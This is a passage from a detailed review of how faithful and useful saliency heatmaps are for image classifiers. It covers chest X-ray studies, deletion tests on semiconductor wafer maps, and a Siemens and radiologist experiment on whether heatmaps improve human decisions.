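The researchers also trained a second copy of the same network and compared its heatmaps with the first copy's. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the methods' pneumothorax heatmaps scored between 0.176 and 0.643, while two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, slightly above RetinaNet's 0.802, but every other method scored below RetinaNet. Similarity usually fell further when the second network had a different design.

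Poor repeatability is weaker evidence against a heatmap method than failing the scrambling test, because two equally accurate networks can use different clues, and their heatmaps should then differ. Unrepeatable heatmaps are still awkward for a hospital, since a routine software update could move the red patch on an X-ray without changing the diagnosis.

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same criteria to X-rays of bones and joints, and again no method met them all. But XRAI and integrated gradients passed the scrambling test, which they had failed on both chest diseases. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the network and images too, so a pass in one study doesn't validate the method for another product.

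### Making the prediction and the map come apart

If a heatmap explains a prediction, the two should normally change together. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) searched for tiny changes to X-rays that would alter one but not the other. They tested seven heatmap methods on two convolutional networks that identified five chest findings.

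The researchers first looked for changes that would reverse the prediction without changing the heatmap. On one X-ray, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the heatmaps stayed much the same. Across the test set, AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, which means the networks almost always rated a healthy X-ray as more likely to show disease than a diseased one. The similarity between the old and new heatmaps was still at least 0.76.

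Then they did the reverse, changing the heatmap without changing the prediction. They shifted the highlighted area towards a square in the top right corner of the image, while AUROC stayed at 0.88. Grad-CAM's maps shifted less than those of the other methods, but they still became more like the target square than like the originals.

For both tests, Zhang and colleagues correlated the size of each change in prediction with the size of the change in the heatmap. The correlation never exceeded 0.26 in the first test or 0.13 in the second. They also found that several methods can agree on a region even when none of them reflects the prediction, so agreement between heatmaps is not reliable evidence that they do.

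The first test is a slightly unfair measure of heatmaps. A network may use the same patch of lung whether or not it finds disease there. Software often rescales every map so that its highest value is red, which makes strong and weak evidence in the same place look identical. The result of the second test is harder to excuse, because the highlighted area moved to a corner with no apparent bearing on the diagnosis.

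The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype. They couldn't inspect its network, so they used three networks of their own to design the altered X-rays, which they then fed to the vendor's software. Its AUROC fell by 8.6%, while its heatmaps stayed very similar (at least 0.88 on the same scale). The effect was much smaller than on the researchers' own networks, but it shows that the weakness can carry over to a system whose details are secret.

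Two physicians on the research team then tried to pick the altered X-ray from each of 270 pairs of original and altered images, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right 121 times, and the one with two years was right 63 times. Guessing would give about 135. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see, which fits the more experienced reader's result. The other reader's score is too far below 135 to be guesswork, so that reader may have noticed a difference and usually chosen the wrong image. Neither reader was making a diagnosis, so the exercise doesn't show whether the altered heatmaps would have misled them.

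These changes came from an optimisation program set up to cause failure. Ordinary variation between scanners is unlikely to produce changes so well suited to causing it, and the study includes no estimate of how often a prediction and its heatmap disagree in normal use.

### Newer networks

The networks in these studies were mostly convolutional designs from 2015 to 2017. Newer designs have not closed the gap with radiologists, at least with the old heatmap methods. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH and tested both on 520 of the CheXlocalize findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

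Hit rates varied widely by finding. The DenseNet's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on NIH images, but pleural thickening only 5.3% of the time on images from two Hanoi hospitals. The transformer's heatmaps never hit a pneumothorax on the NIH images.

Part of the transformer's poor score probably comes from using Grad-CAM on a design it doesn't suit. Chapagai and colleagues did not test methods made for transformers. Wollek and colleagues compared an attention-based method of this kind with Grad-CAM, measuring how much of the highlighted area lay inside the true outline of a pneumothorax, averaged over many cutoffs. On their main set of outlined images, the share was 16% for the attention-based method and 11% for Grad-CAM, so most of the highlighted area was outside the outline with both methods.

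Models that match images with text also often miss the regions a radiologist would mark. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them by giving each model the name of a finding and checking where its map peaked. The best, CARZero, had an average hit rate of 33.4% on the CheXlocalize findings, compared with 3.2% for the general-purpose CLIP. In separate datasets, CARZero hit 83.7% of pneumonias but only 5.6% of pneumothoraces. None of the models had extra training for these tasks.

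3D scans can be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked its core.

Designing a model for localisation helps. *CLARiTy* (2025) presents a vision transformer that locates findings on chest X-rays without Grad-CAM. Its gains are clearest on nodules and masses, which cover the smallest part of the image. On masses, it scored 0.326 for localisation, compared with 0.118 for an earlier localisation model using images of the same resolution.

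### Does a sensible-looking map mean a correct answer?

A radiologist with a new patient has no reference outline, so Chapagai and colleagues tested a check that software could do automatically. They measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. Their score is the share of the heatmap's colour that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 90% of the colour falls in a chest that fills 60% of the image, the score is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1.

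The DenseNet's heatmaps typically scored about 1.6 whether the network was right or wrong. At the NIH and Stanford, the score separated true findings from false alarms no better than chance. In Hanoi, the score did somewhat better, but still worse than the network's confidence. There, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%.

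This makes sense if a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, such as a blood vessel that looks like a nodule. The heatmap then marks a plausible spot because the feature there caused the error. A radiologist might still recognise the vessel, which the automatic check can't do, and the study had no human readers. But the study gives little reason to be reassured by a heatmap that marks the lungs.

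### A bad map or a bad model

When a heatmap misses the lesion, the model may have used the lesion and the heatmap failed to show it, or the model may have used something else and the heatmap showed that correctly. Both cases get the same localisation score, and the CheXlocalize paper acknowledges that its analysis can't tell them apart.

Their result for support devices could reflect a heatmap that misses what the network uses, or a network that uses the wrong features. The network recognises tubes and wires so reliably that it may well be using them, and a coarse heatmap could miss such thin objects. But patients with tubes are often very ill, and staff often X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, so the network could be recognising that kind of image instead. In Wollek and colleagues' study, some heatmaps highlighted the chest drain and not the pneumothorax. Those heatmaps are more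 likely to be accurate maps of a network that relies on the wrong feature.

A good localisation score can mislead in the same way. If a network relies on a side marker but a faulty heatmap happens to highlight the nodule, the heatmap still scores well. This is a real concern because XRAI had the best localisation in the 2020 study but failed the scrambling test.

In CheXlocalize, seven heatmap methods produced different localisation scores for the same network, so the methods must cause at least some of the misses. *CLARiTy* supports this conclusion. With the network's weights fixed, refitting only the step that turns its maps into boxes improved localisation on new sets of X-rays. Luo and colleagues found that models which recognised diseases better also localised them better, which suggests that weak networks cause some misses too.

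For certain networks the arithmetic narrows the question. DenseNet-121 averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image and adds up the weighted results to get a score. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per feature map loses nothing. As Chapagai and colleagues explain, the map before negative values are removed is an exact division of the score:

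average of the map's cells = score − bias

The bias is a fixed number that the network adds for each finding, and the score is the value before conversion to a probability. If the four cells of a tiny map hold 6, 2, −1 and 1, their average is 2, and with a bias of −1 the score is 1. The cell with 6 contributed the most. If that cell lies over the shoulder, the final step of the calculation took its strongest evidence from there, which suggests that the network, rather than the heatmap, is at fault. This isn't proof, because earlier layers mix information from neighbouring areas, so some of the evidence in the shoulder cell may have come from the lung.

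To find out which regions drove the classifier's output, researchers have to change the image and see how the output changes. The marker swap on the COVID-19 X-rays did this, as do deletion tests, which remove the highlighted pixels.

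## Do heatmaps show what the model used? Tests on semiconductor wafers

A wafer map suits a deletion test because it contains little except the evidence. A wafer is a disc of silicon carrying many chips, which engineers call dies. The factory tests each die and records the results as a grid, called a wafer map. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (Tolani, 2026) describes a grid in which 0 stands for the background around the disc, 1 for a working die and 2 for a failed one.

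Failed dies that form a shape often point to a faulty production step. *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (2026) lists possible causes for several patterns.

| Pattern of failed dies | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Cluster in the centre | Irregular radio-frequency operation or liquid flow |
| Cluster on one part of the edge | Irregular temperature in a heating step, or impurities from a valve |
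| Ring around the whole edge | Abnormal temperature control during rapid heating |
| Scratch (a continuous line) | Damage from transfer robots, handling or polishing |

A scratch near the edge can look like an edge cluster, but an engineer would inspect the handling equipment if it were a scratch and adjust the heating if it were a cluster.

Most research uses the public benchmark WM-811K. It contains 811,457 maps from 46,393 production lots, according to *Advanced Clustering Framework for Semiconductor Image Analytics* (2025). Experts sorted 172,950 of them into nine classes: eight patterns and "none", which makes up about 85% of the labelled maps. Some labels are debatable because maps from different classes can look very similar, according to *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026).

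An engineer can see a ring of failed dies without a heatmap, but can't see whether the classifier used the ring. Tolani showed that the classifier might not need it. Tolani changed every failed die to a working one, leaving only their layout, and trained a network to tell the eight patterns apart. The network still recognised edge rings with an F1 score of 0.900, compared with 0.972 when the failed dies were visible, possibly because certain layouts are prone to edge rings. For scratches, the layout alone gave an F1 score of only 0.207, compared with 0.699 for the complete map. Networks trained on complete maps could also rely on the layout, though these results don't prove that they do. That shortcut might fail when a factory introduces a new product.

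### Erasing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test measures how faithfully a heatmap shows what the model used. Suppose a network gives a wafer map a 0.95 probability of "scratch", and someone wants to test the heatmap for that prediction.

1. The tester ranks all the pixels from the highest value on the heatmap to the lowest.
2. They erase the top tenth, for instance by giving those pixels the background value, and run the network again. The probability falls to 0.40.
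3. They go back to the original map, erase a tenth of the pixels at random, and run the network once more. The probability falls only to 0.90.

Erasing the highlighted pixels lowered the score by 0.55, while erasing the same number of random pixels lowered it by 0.05, so the heatmap highlighted pixels that were important to the network's output. The random comparison is essential because erasing enough of any image usually lowers the score.

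The full test continues until the whole image is gone. If p(f) is the probability after erasing a fraction f of the pixels, the deletion score is the area under the curve:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ p(f) df

| Share erased | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Random order | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

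A lower deletion score is better because it means the probability fell quickly. In an insertion test, the tester starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good heatmap raises the probability quickly and gets a high score.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that a heatmap's appearance can therefore change a great deal without affecting its score. A map with one small red spot can get the same score as a map that is red nearly everywhere, although an inspector would interpret them quite differently.

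### Four networks on the wafer benchmark

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li applied these tests to four networks, using wafer maps resized to 64 × 64 pixels. DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention modules are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer that cuts each map into 256 squares. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but it gradually merges neighbouring squares and ends with a coarse grid, as a convolutional network does.

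They used Grad-CAM for every network except ViT-Tiny, for which they used Attention Rollout. ViT-Tiny gathers information from all the squares into a summary and classifies the map from that. Attention Rollout estimates how much each square contributed to the summary by multiplying the attention weights of all 12 layers:

rollout = (½A₁₂ + ½I) × … × (½A₁ + ½I)

Here A₁ to A₁₂ are the layers' tables of attention weights. The identity matrix I accounts for the information each square carries over unchanged from the previous layer. The method uses no gradients, so it produces the same map for every class.

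As a control, they also ran RISE on all four networks. RISE hides random parts of a map 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the probability high. If a wafer usually scores 0.9 when a certain spot is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, that spot appears bright in the heatmap.

The table gives deletion scores for one trained copy of each network on 198 test maps, 22 from each class. The tester erased pixels by setting them to zero, the background value.

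| Network and heatmap | Heatmap order | Random order | RISE order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |

Grad-CAM did about as well as a random pixel order on both convolutional networks and barely better on Swin-Tiny. Erasing the top tenth of the pixels lowered ViT-Tiny's probability by 0.49 on average, but DenseNet121's by only 0.14 and ResNet18's by 0.05. The four networks ranked in the same order in all three training runs.

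The ResNet18 heatmaps had nearly the same red blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. DenseNet121's blobs were usually in a lower corner, although the two networks were equally accurate. An engineer looking at the usual overlay could easily miss the repetition, because the wafer's pattern shows through the colour and makes the blob seem to vary. It is much clearer when the heatmap is shown without the wafer.

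Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains some of this. Swin-Tiny shrinks a 64-pixel map to 2 × 2 cells by its last stage, so Grad-CAM can give only one value to each quarter of the wafer. Standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink images just as much. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM also failed on ViT-Tiny, which keeps a 16 × 16 grid, scoring 0.492 against 0.480 for random order.

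### Matching the heatmap to the network

Jia and colleagues propose that a heatmap is more faithful when it comes directly from the parts of the network that carry information to the decision. Attention Rollout uses ViT-Tiny's attention weights directly, whereas Grad-CAM relies on gradients. Tracing the weights through every layer also helped. A map made from the last layer's attention alone did worse, scoring 0.367.

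ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate network, with a balanced accuracy of 79.9% against 90.1% for the two convolutional ones. A weak classifier might depend on fewer pixels, which would make its heatmap look better in a deletion test. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison on 140 wafer maps that all four networks had classified correctly. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps scored 0.216 and the others scored between 0.452 and 0.554, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

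They advise choosing a heatmap method by how the network handles position rather than by whether it is a transformer. They recommend Grad-CAM for networks that keep a shrinking grid, including Swin-Tiny, and Attention Rollout for networks like ViT-Tiny. The wafer results support the recommendation for Attention Rollout much better than the one for Grad-CAM, which improved little on random order.

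RISE beat both methods on every network. This suggests that each network did depend on a fairly small set of pixels and that Grad-CAM missed them. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it finds important pixels by hiding them, and the test then hides them again. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) acknowledges the same advantage for its own masking method. RISE also needs 4,000 runs of the network per image, so Jia and colleagues suggest it for offline audits rather than for an inspector's screen.

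The results changed on the product photographs of MVTec AD, where the networks only had to tell good products from defective ones. Among the original pairings, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best deletion score (0.413) and Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst (0.770). RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938. Yet Attention Rollout overlapped the real defects most (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM), so good localisation evidently doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

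This part of the study used one training run per network, and the networks had already learned from everyday photographs, which may explain the reversal. The test may also work less well here because a flat patch on a photograph of leather can look like damage, which would keep the "defective" score high whatever the tester erased.

### Erased images are unlike real ones

That problem illustrates the main objection to deletion tests. As with occlusion, a score may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data rather than because evidence is missing. Gomez and colleagues make this criticism of both deletion and insertion scores. On a wafer map, erasing dies in the middle of the disc leaves holes that no real wafer has.

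Comparing with random erasure helps because randomly erased maps are strange too. But hundreds of scattered holes make a map strange in a different way than a single large hole does, and the network may respond differently to each.

Many researchers therefore blur the chosen pixels instead of blanking them, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) does. When Jia and colleagues tried this on the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny lost its lead. ResNet18 scored 0.559, DenseNet121 0.681, ViT-Tiny 0.693 and Swin-Tiny 0.700. They argue that blurring suits wafer maps poorly, because a blurred cluster of failed dies is still partly visible and the network stays confident. That is plausible, and blurred wafer maps are also unnatural, since real ones contain only three values. Still, the change in ranking means that a deletion score depends on the erasing method as well as the network and the heatmap method, so papers should report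 all three with the score.

Another option is to retrain the network on erased images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. If the new network does just as well without the highlighted pixels, they were not essential to the task. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites a benchmark of this kind in which several heatmap methods did little better than random rankings. However, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the original heatmaps, and it may have learned to use other evidence. The ROAD method avoids retraining by filling the gaps with more natural-looking values. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) instead weights each step of the test by how normal the erased image looks.

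Transformers allow a cleaner solution, called attention masking, which blocks the chosen squares inside the network so that nothing has to replace them. Poolpol and colleagues compared this with ordinary erasure on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. When they filled the erased areas with black, random order scored 0.355 and all the heatmap methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. With attention masking, random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a gradient-based version of Attention Rollout both scored 0.336.

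So a heatmap can fail to beat random order because of the test. The test probably doesn't fully explain Grad-CAM's failure on the wafers, since the same test clearly separated Attention Rollout and RISE from random order. But the MRI result is evidence against a simple rule for matching methods to networks, because Grad-CAM was among the best methods on a transformer.

Good heatmap scores should also be interpreted with caution. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing measures. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that deletion and insertion tests can also give conflicting results. In the wafer study, Swin-Tiny did better than both convolutional networks on deletion but worse than both on insertion.

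### Heatmaps published without a test

Jia and colleagues complain that most industrial papers show heatmaps without testing them. One of their examples is the 2025 wafer paper *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model*, which interprets Grad-CAM maps by eye. The paper describes the model as focusing on the centre of the defect when it was right and on surrounding noise or edges when it was wrong.

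The complaint also applies to two steel papers from 2026. *Leakage-Safe Machine Learning for Hydrogen Embrittlement Detection in 316L Stainless Steel* (2026) uses Grad-CAM on microscope images of steel damaged by hydrogen. Because the highlighted areas match known damage, it infers that the classifier probably relies on physical features rather than imaging artefacts. The paper states that this analysis is qualitative and covers only six images, three of each kind.

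*A Masked Autoencoder Approach to Unsupervised Steel Surface Defect Recognition* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ by eye. On crazing, a web of fine cracks covering the whole surface, Grad-CAM highlighted areas across the image, while Grad-CAM++ concentrated its highlighting towards the centre. Both highlighted areas contain cracks, so a visual comparison can't show which map better reflects the network. A deletion test could at least show which map's top pixels mattered more to the network's output.

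*Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints*, a welding paper, comes closer to a real test. Mobaraki and colleagues erased 5%, 25% and 50% of the highlighted pixels and checked whether the model's confidence fell. But they analysed only the heatmaps for which it did fall, then concluded that the models focus on the correct regions. The paper doesn't report how many heatmaps failed the test or how erasing random pixels would have affected confidence.

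The missing comparison would take little compute. Testing 200 images in 20 steps each, once in heatmap order and once in random order, takes 8,000 runs of the network, twice as many as RISE needs for a single image.

Some industrial papers do more than judge heatmaps by appearance. In *CBAM-enhanced lightweight CNN for wafer map defect classification* (2026), Khatun, Al Farid and colleagues, whom Jia and colleagues also criticise, used occlusion as well as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Occlusion does test how the network responds when parts of the image are covered. For four wafer patterns, *ABIGX* (2023) reports deletion scores of 0.040 for its own method, 0.052 for integrated gradients and 0.236 for a plain gradient map. It also compares the heatmaps with marked fault pixels, so readers can judge faithfulness and localisation separately.

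## The experiment with Siemens factory workers and radiologists

A deletion test can show whether a heatmap reflects a network's output, but it can't show whether the heatmap helps inspectors or radiologists make better decisions, because none of them take part in it. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, the source of the circuit board and lung lesion examples, tested this directly. Some experts received an AI score and others received the same score with a heatmap, and the study compared how many images each group judged correctly. The article appeared in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024. Its main results match those in the preprint from earlier that year, and it adds confidence intervals.

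### Two experiments with the same design

The factory experiment took place at a Siemens site in Zug, Switzerland, over ten days in the summer of 2021. The participants were production workers, quality engineers and team leaders who already knew the products. Each looked at 200 photographs, 50 for each of four types of circuit board, and clicked "approve" or "reject". Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component or one mounted the wrong way round. Participants had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board, and could not go back to an earlier board.

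Every worker saw a reference picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score. The researchers warned the workers that the AI could make mistakes but didn't say how often. The researchers randomly chose which workers would also see an anomaly map. The final analysis covers 22 workers without the map and 26 with it.

The X-ray experiment ran online in February and March 2024. The analysis covers 113 American radiologists, of whom 61 saw only the AI's score and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. They looked at 50 chest X-rays and answered whether each one showed at least one lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. The radiologists had 35 minutes, or 42 seconds per image on average, and could enlarge any part of an X-ray by moving the mouse over it.

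In each experiment, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion. The AI made five mistakes in each, two misses and three false alarms, so its error rate was 2.5% for the boards and 10% for the X-rays.

Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. In both experiments, the people with heatmaps had about three and a half more years of experience than those without. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps barely changed when the researchers adjusted for experience and, in the factory experiment, also for age, gender and education.

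### The results

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Sensitivity | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity (derived) | 95.2% | 99.6% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Right AI predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
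| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

Senoner and colleagues don't report specificity, but it follows from the two rows above it:

specificity = 2 × balanced accuracy − sensitivity

For workers with score-only AI, this gives 2 × 88.6 − 82.0 = 95.2%.

Heatmaps raised factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps were no slower, and their results varied less from person to person.

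Of the 28 defective boards, workers who saw only the AI's score found about 23 on average, and workers who also saw heatmaps found about 26. Those who saw only the score rejected about 8 of the 172 good boards, while those with heatmaps rejected fewer than one. The AI alone found 26 defective boards and wrongly flagged 3 good ones. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI on both measures, even though they knew the products and had a reference picture.

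Workers who saw only the AI's scores did worse because they overruled scores that were right. Of the 23 defective boards they found, the AI had missed one or two, so they must have approved four or five of the 26 it had correctly flagged. This is probably because a low score doesn't show where to look. Someone who searches a crowded board for a few seconds and finds nothing wrong may conclude that the AI has made a mistake. With an anomaly map, the worker can go straight to the bright spot and compare it with the reference picture. Workers with the map approved only about two of the boards that the AI had correctly flagged.

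Heatmaps raised radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points compared with the AI's score alone (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with only the score suspected a lesion on about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays, and those with heatmaps on about 10.

Senoner and colleagues attribute the two groups' equal sensitivity to the radiologists' caution about missing a lesion, which would have led them to answer "yes" when in doubt. Consistent with this, radiologists in both groups found more lesions than the AI, 6.3 on average against 5, but raised many more false alarms. Their ordinary accuracy was 79% with heatmaps and 71% without, against 90% for the AI. The heatmap group's balanced accuracy, however, was slightly higher than the AI's 82.2%.

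### Accepting right answers and overruling wrong ones

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help experts follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, and in their discussion they attribute the improvement to both. They say this just after a factory result and may have meant only the factory, but they refer to "domain experts" in general, and the abstract describes heatmaps in the same way. In a summary of the Siemens result for an industry audience, Senoner and Feuerriegel likewise wrote that workers with heatmaps "knew better when to trust the AI".

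Both under-reliance and over-reliance fell among the factory workers when they had heatmaps. With heatmaps, they overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, up from 86.4%, and 19 of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone. The radiologists, however, overruled fewer of the AI's errors with heatmaps (50.8%) than without them (57.7%). They improved only because they accepted more of its correct predictions.

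Percentages make the two effects look similar in size, but the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. Converting them into images gives a clearer picture:

| Change with a heatmap, per person | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory (200 boards) | 195 × 5.1% = 9.9 more | 5 × 10.5% = 0.5 more |
| Radiology (50 X-rays) | 45 × 9.7% = 4.4 more | 5 × 6.9% = 0.3 fewer |

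The heatmaps helped mainly by making experts less likely to reject correct predictions. Even in the factory, about 95% of the additional correct answers came from accepting correct predictions. Balanced accuracy weights a defective board about six times as heavily as a good one, but even by that measure, better overruling of wrong predictions could explain at most about a sixth of the workers' gain.

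The radiologists' lower rate of overruling wrong predictions may be due to chance. The difference is a third of an image per person, and Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test of it. Their other comparisons between the groups use one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, so such a test would not have detected harm. Of the four hypotheses they registered before the experiments, one concerned accepting right predictions and none concerned overruling wrong ones. The radiology result gives no evidence that heatmaps help doctors catch an AI's errors, and only a weak hint that they hinder it.

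The reported averages also partly show which of the AI's errors the radiologists missed. The AI flagged 5 of the 7 lesions and the radiologists found 6.3, so they must have found at least 1.3 of the 2 it had missed. Those with heatmaps overruled only 2.5 of the AI's 5 errors, so they dismissed at most 1.2 of its 3 false alarms and usually agreed with a false alarm. A heatmap may make a false alarm more convincing if the highlighted spot resembles a lesion.

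The radiologists' results fit the pattern Müller found for image-focused tasks. Several studies in that review also found that saliency maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. The Siemens workers are an exception because they also became better at spotting the AI's errors.

The radiologists became more accurate despite overruling fewer of the AI's errors because the AI was right on nine X-rays out of ten. If the rates in the table held for other models, the heatmap would raise ordinary accuracy whenever the AI was right on more than 6.9/(9.7 + 6.9), or about 42%, of the images. Nearly any AI a hospital would consider buying should pass that threshold. But a small gain in accuracy might not be worthwhile if the additional errors were missed cancers and the additional correct answers were healthy patients correctly cleared.

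### What happens when defects are rare

On a real production line, far fewer than 14% of the boards may be defective. Suppose that 10 boards in 1,000 have a defect, and that workers catch defects and pass good boards at the same rates as in the experiment. With score-only AI they would find 10 × 82.0%, or about 8, of the defective boards. They would also reject 990 × 4.8%, or about 48, of the good ones. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

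| Who decides | Defective boards found (of 10) | Good boards rejected (of 990) | Share of rejected boards with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with score only | 8 | 48 | 15% |
| AI alone | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| Workers with heatmap | 9 | 4 | 70% |

The heatmap would stop one more defective board from reaching a customer and prevent about 44 good boards from being rejected. Because the published averages are rounded, the true number of good boards rejected with heatmaps could be anywhere from about 2 to 5. Which of these benefits matters more to the company depends on what it does with rejected boards. Losing 48 boards may be a serious expense if it scraps them all, but if someone inspects them again, the cost is mostly labour.

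The assumption that people behave the same way when defects are rare is strong. A worker who sees one defect in a hundred boards instead of one in seven may search less carefully and approve boards more readily. Workers would then miss more defects and reject fewer good boards, leaving fewer false rejections for the heatmap to prevent.

The same reasoning applied to the X-rays shows how badly this assumption can fail. According to the preprint, about 1 in 500 chest X-rays shows a lung nodule, or 2 in 1,000. At the rates from the experiment, radiologists reading 1,000 X-rays would suspect a lesion in about 321 healthy patients with score-only AI and about 228 with heatmaps. It's hard to imagine radiologists in ordinary practice sending between a fifth and a third of healthy people for a CT scan, so they were probably much quicker to suspect a lesion in the experiment than they are at work.

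Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects and lesions were unusually common in their images. They argue that this probably had little effect on their findings, since both groups saw the same images. That is a good defence of the conclusion that heatmaps helped in the experiment, but it doesn't show that they would help by the same amount on a production line or in a hospital.

### People who had never inspected a circuit board

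The researchers repeated the factory task, using the same boards and reference pictures, with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They added a third group that got no AI help, so this is the only experiment that shows whether the score itself was useful. They left such a group out of the Siemens and radiology experiments to keep the two main groups as large as possible.

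| 430 non-experts | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Right AI predictions accepted | – | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The score raised balanced accuracy by 9.0 points, and the heatmap raised it by a further 6.3. With the heatmap, the non-experts accepted more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones, as the Siemens workers had.

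Senoner and colleagues expected non-experts to benefit less, because people who don't know the product usually have less to compare an explanation with. The Siemens workers gained slightly more than the non-experts, 7.7 points against 6.3, but the confidence intervals (3.3 to 12.0 and 2.8 to 9.7) largely overlap, so there is little evidence that expertise made the heatmap more useful. Perhaps the heatmap mainly helped by showing people which part of the board to compare with the reference picture, a comparison that takes little knowledge of electronics.

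Experience still made a large difference. Non-experts with a heatmap did slightly worse than Siemens workers without one, and much worse than the AI alone. This comparison between the two groups is rough, though, because the non-experts could earn a bonus of up to $3 for finding defects, and half of the 861 people who started either dropped out or didn't meet the inclusion criteria.

The researchers chose the board task for this experiment because faultless boards of one type always look the same, so a beginner can compare a board with the reference. Healthy chests vary too much for such a comparison.

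### Why the factory workers gained more

The heatmap's effect on the factory workers was unusually large for this kind of research. Researchers often compare studies that use different tasks by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Calculated this way from the published test statistics, the heatmap's effect on balanced accuracy was about 1.0 for the Siemens workers, 0.5 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the non-experts.

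Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with 7,706 participants and found that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction had an average benefit of only 0.09. The average was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The analysis covers several kinds of explanation, and marks on an image may help more than most, but a factory that installs heatmaps may not see a benefit as large as the one at Siemens.

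Heatmaps may have helped the factory workers more than the radiologists because the workers had a better AI. The board AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 82.2% for the X-ray AI. In both experiments, people who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, by 7.0 points in the factory and 3.1 in radiology, while people who also saw heatmaps did slightly better than it, by 0.7 and 1.6 points. If heatmaps mostly stop experts from rejecting good advice, they should help more when the AI is right more often.

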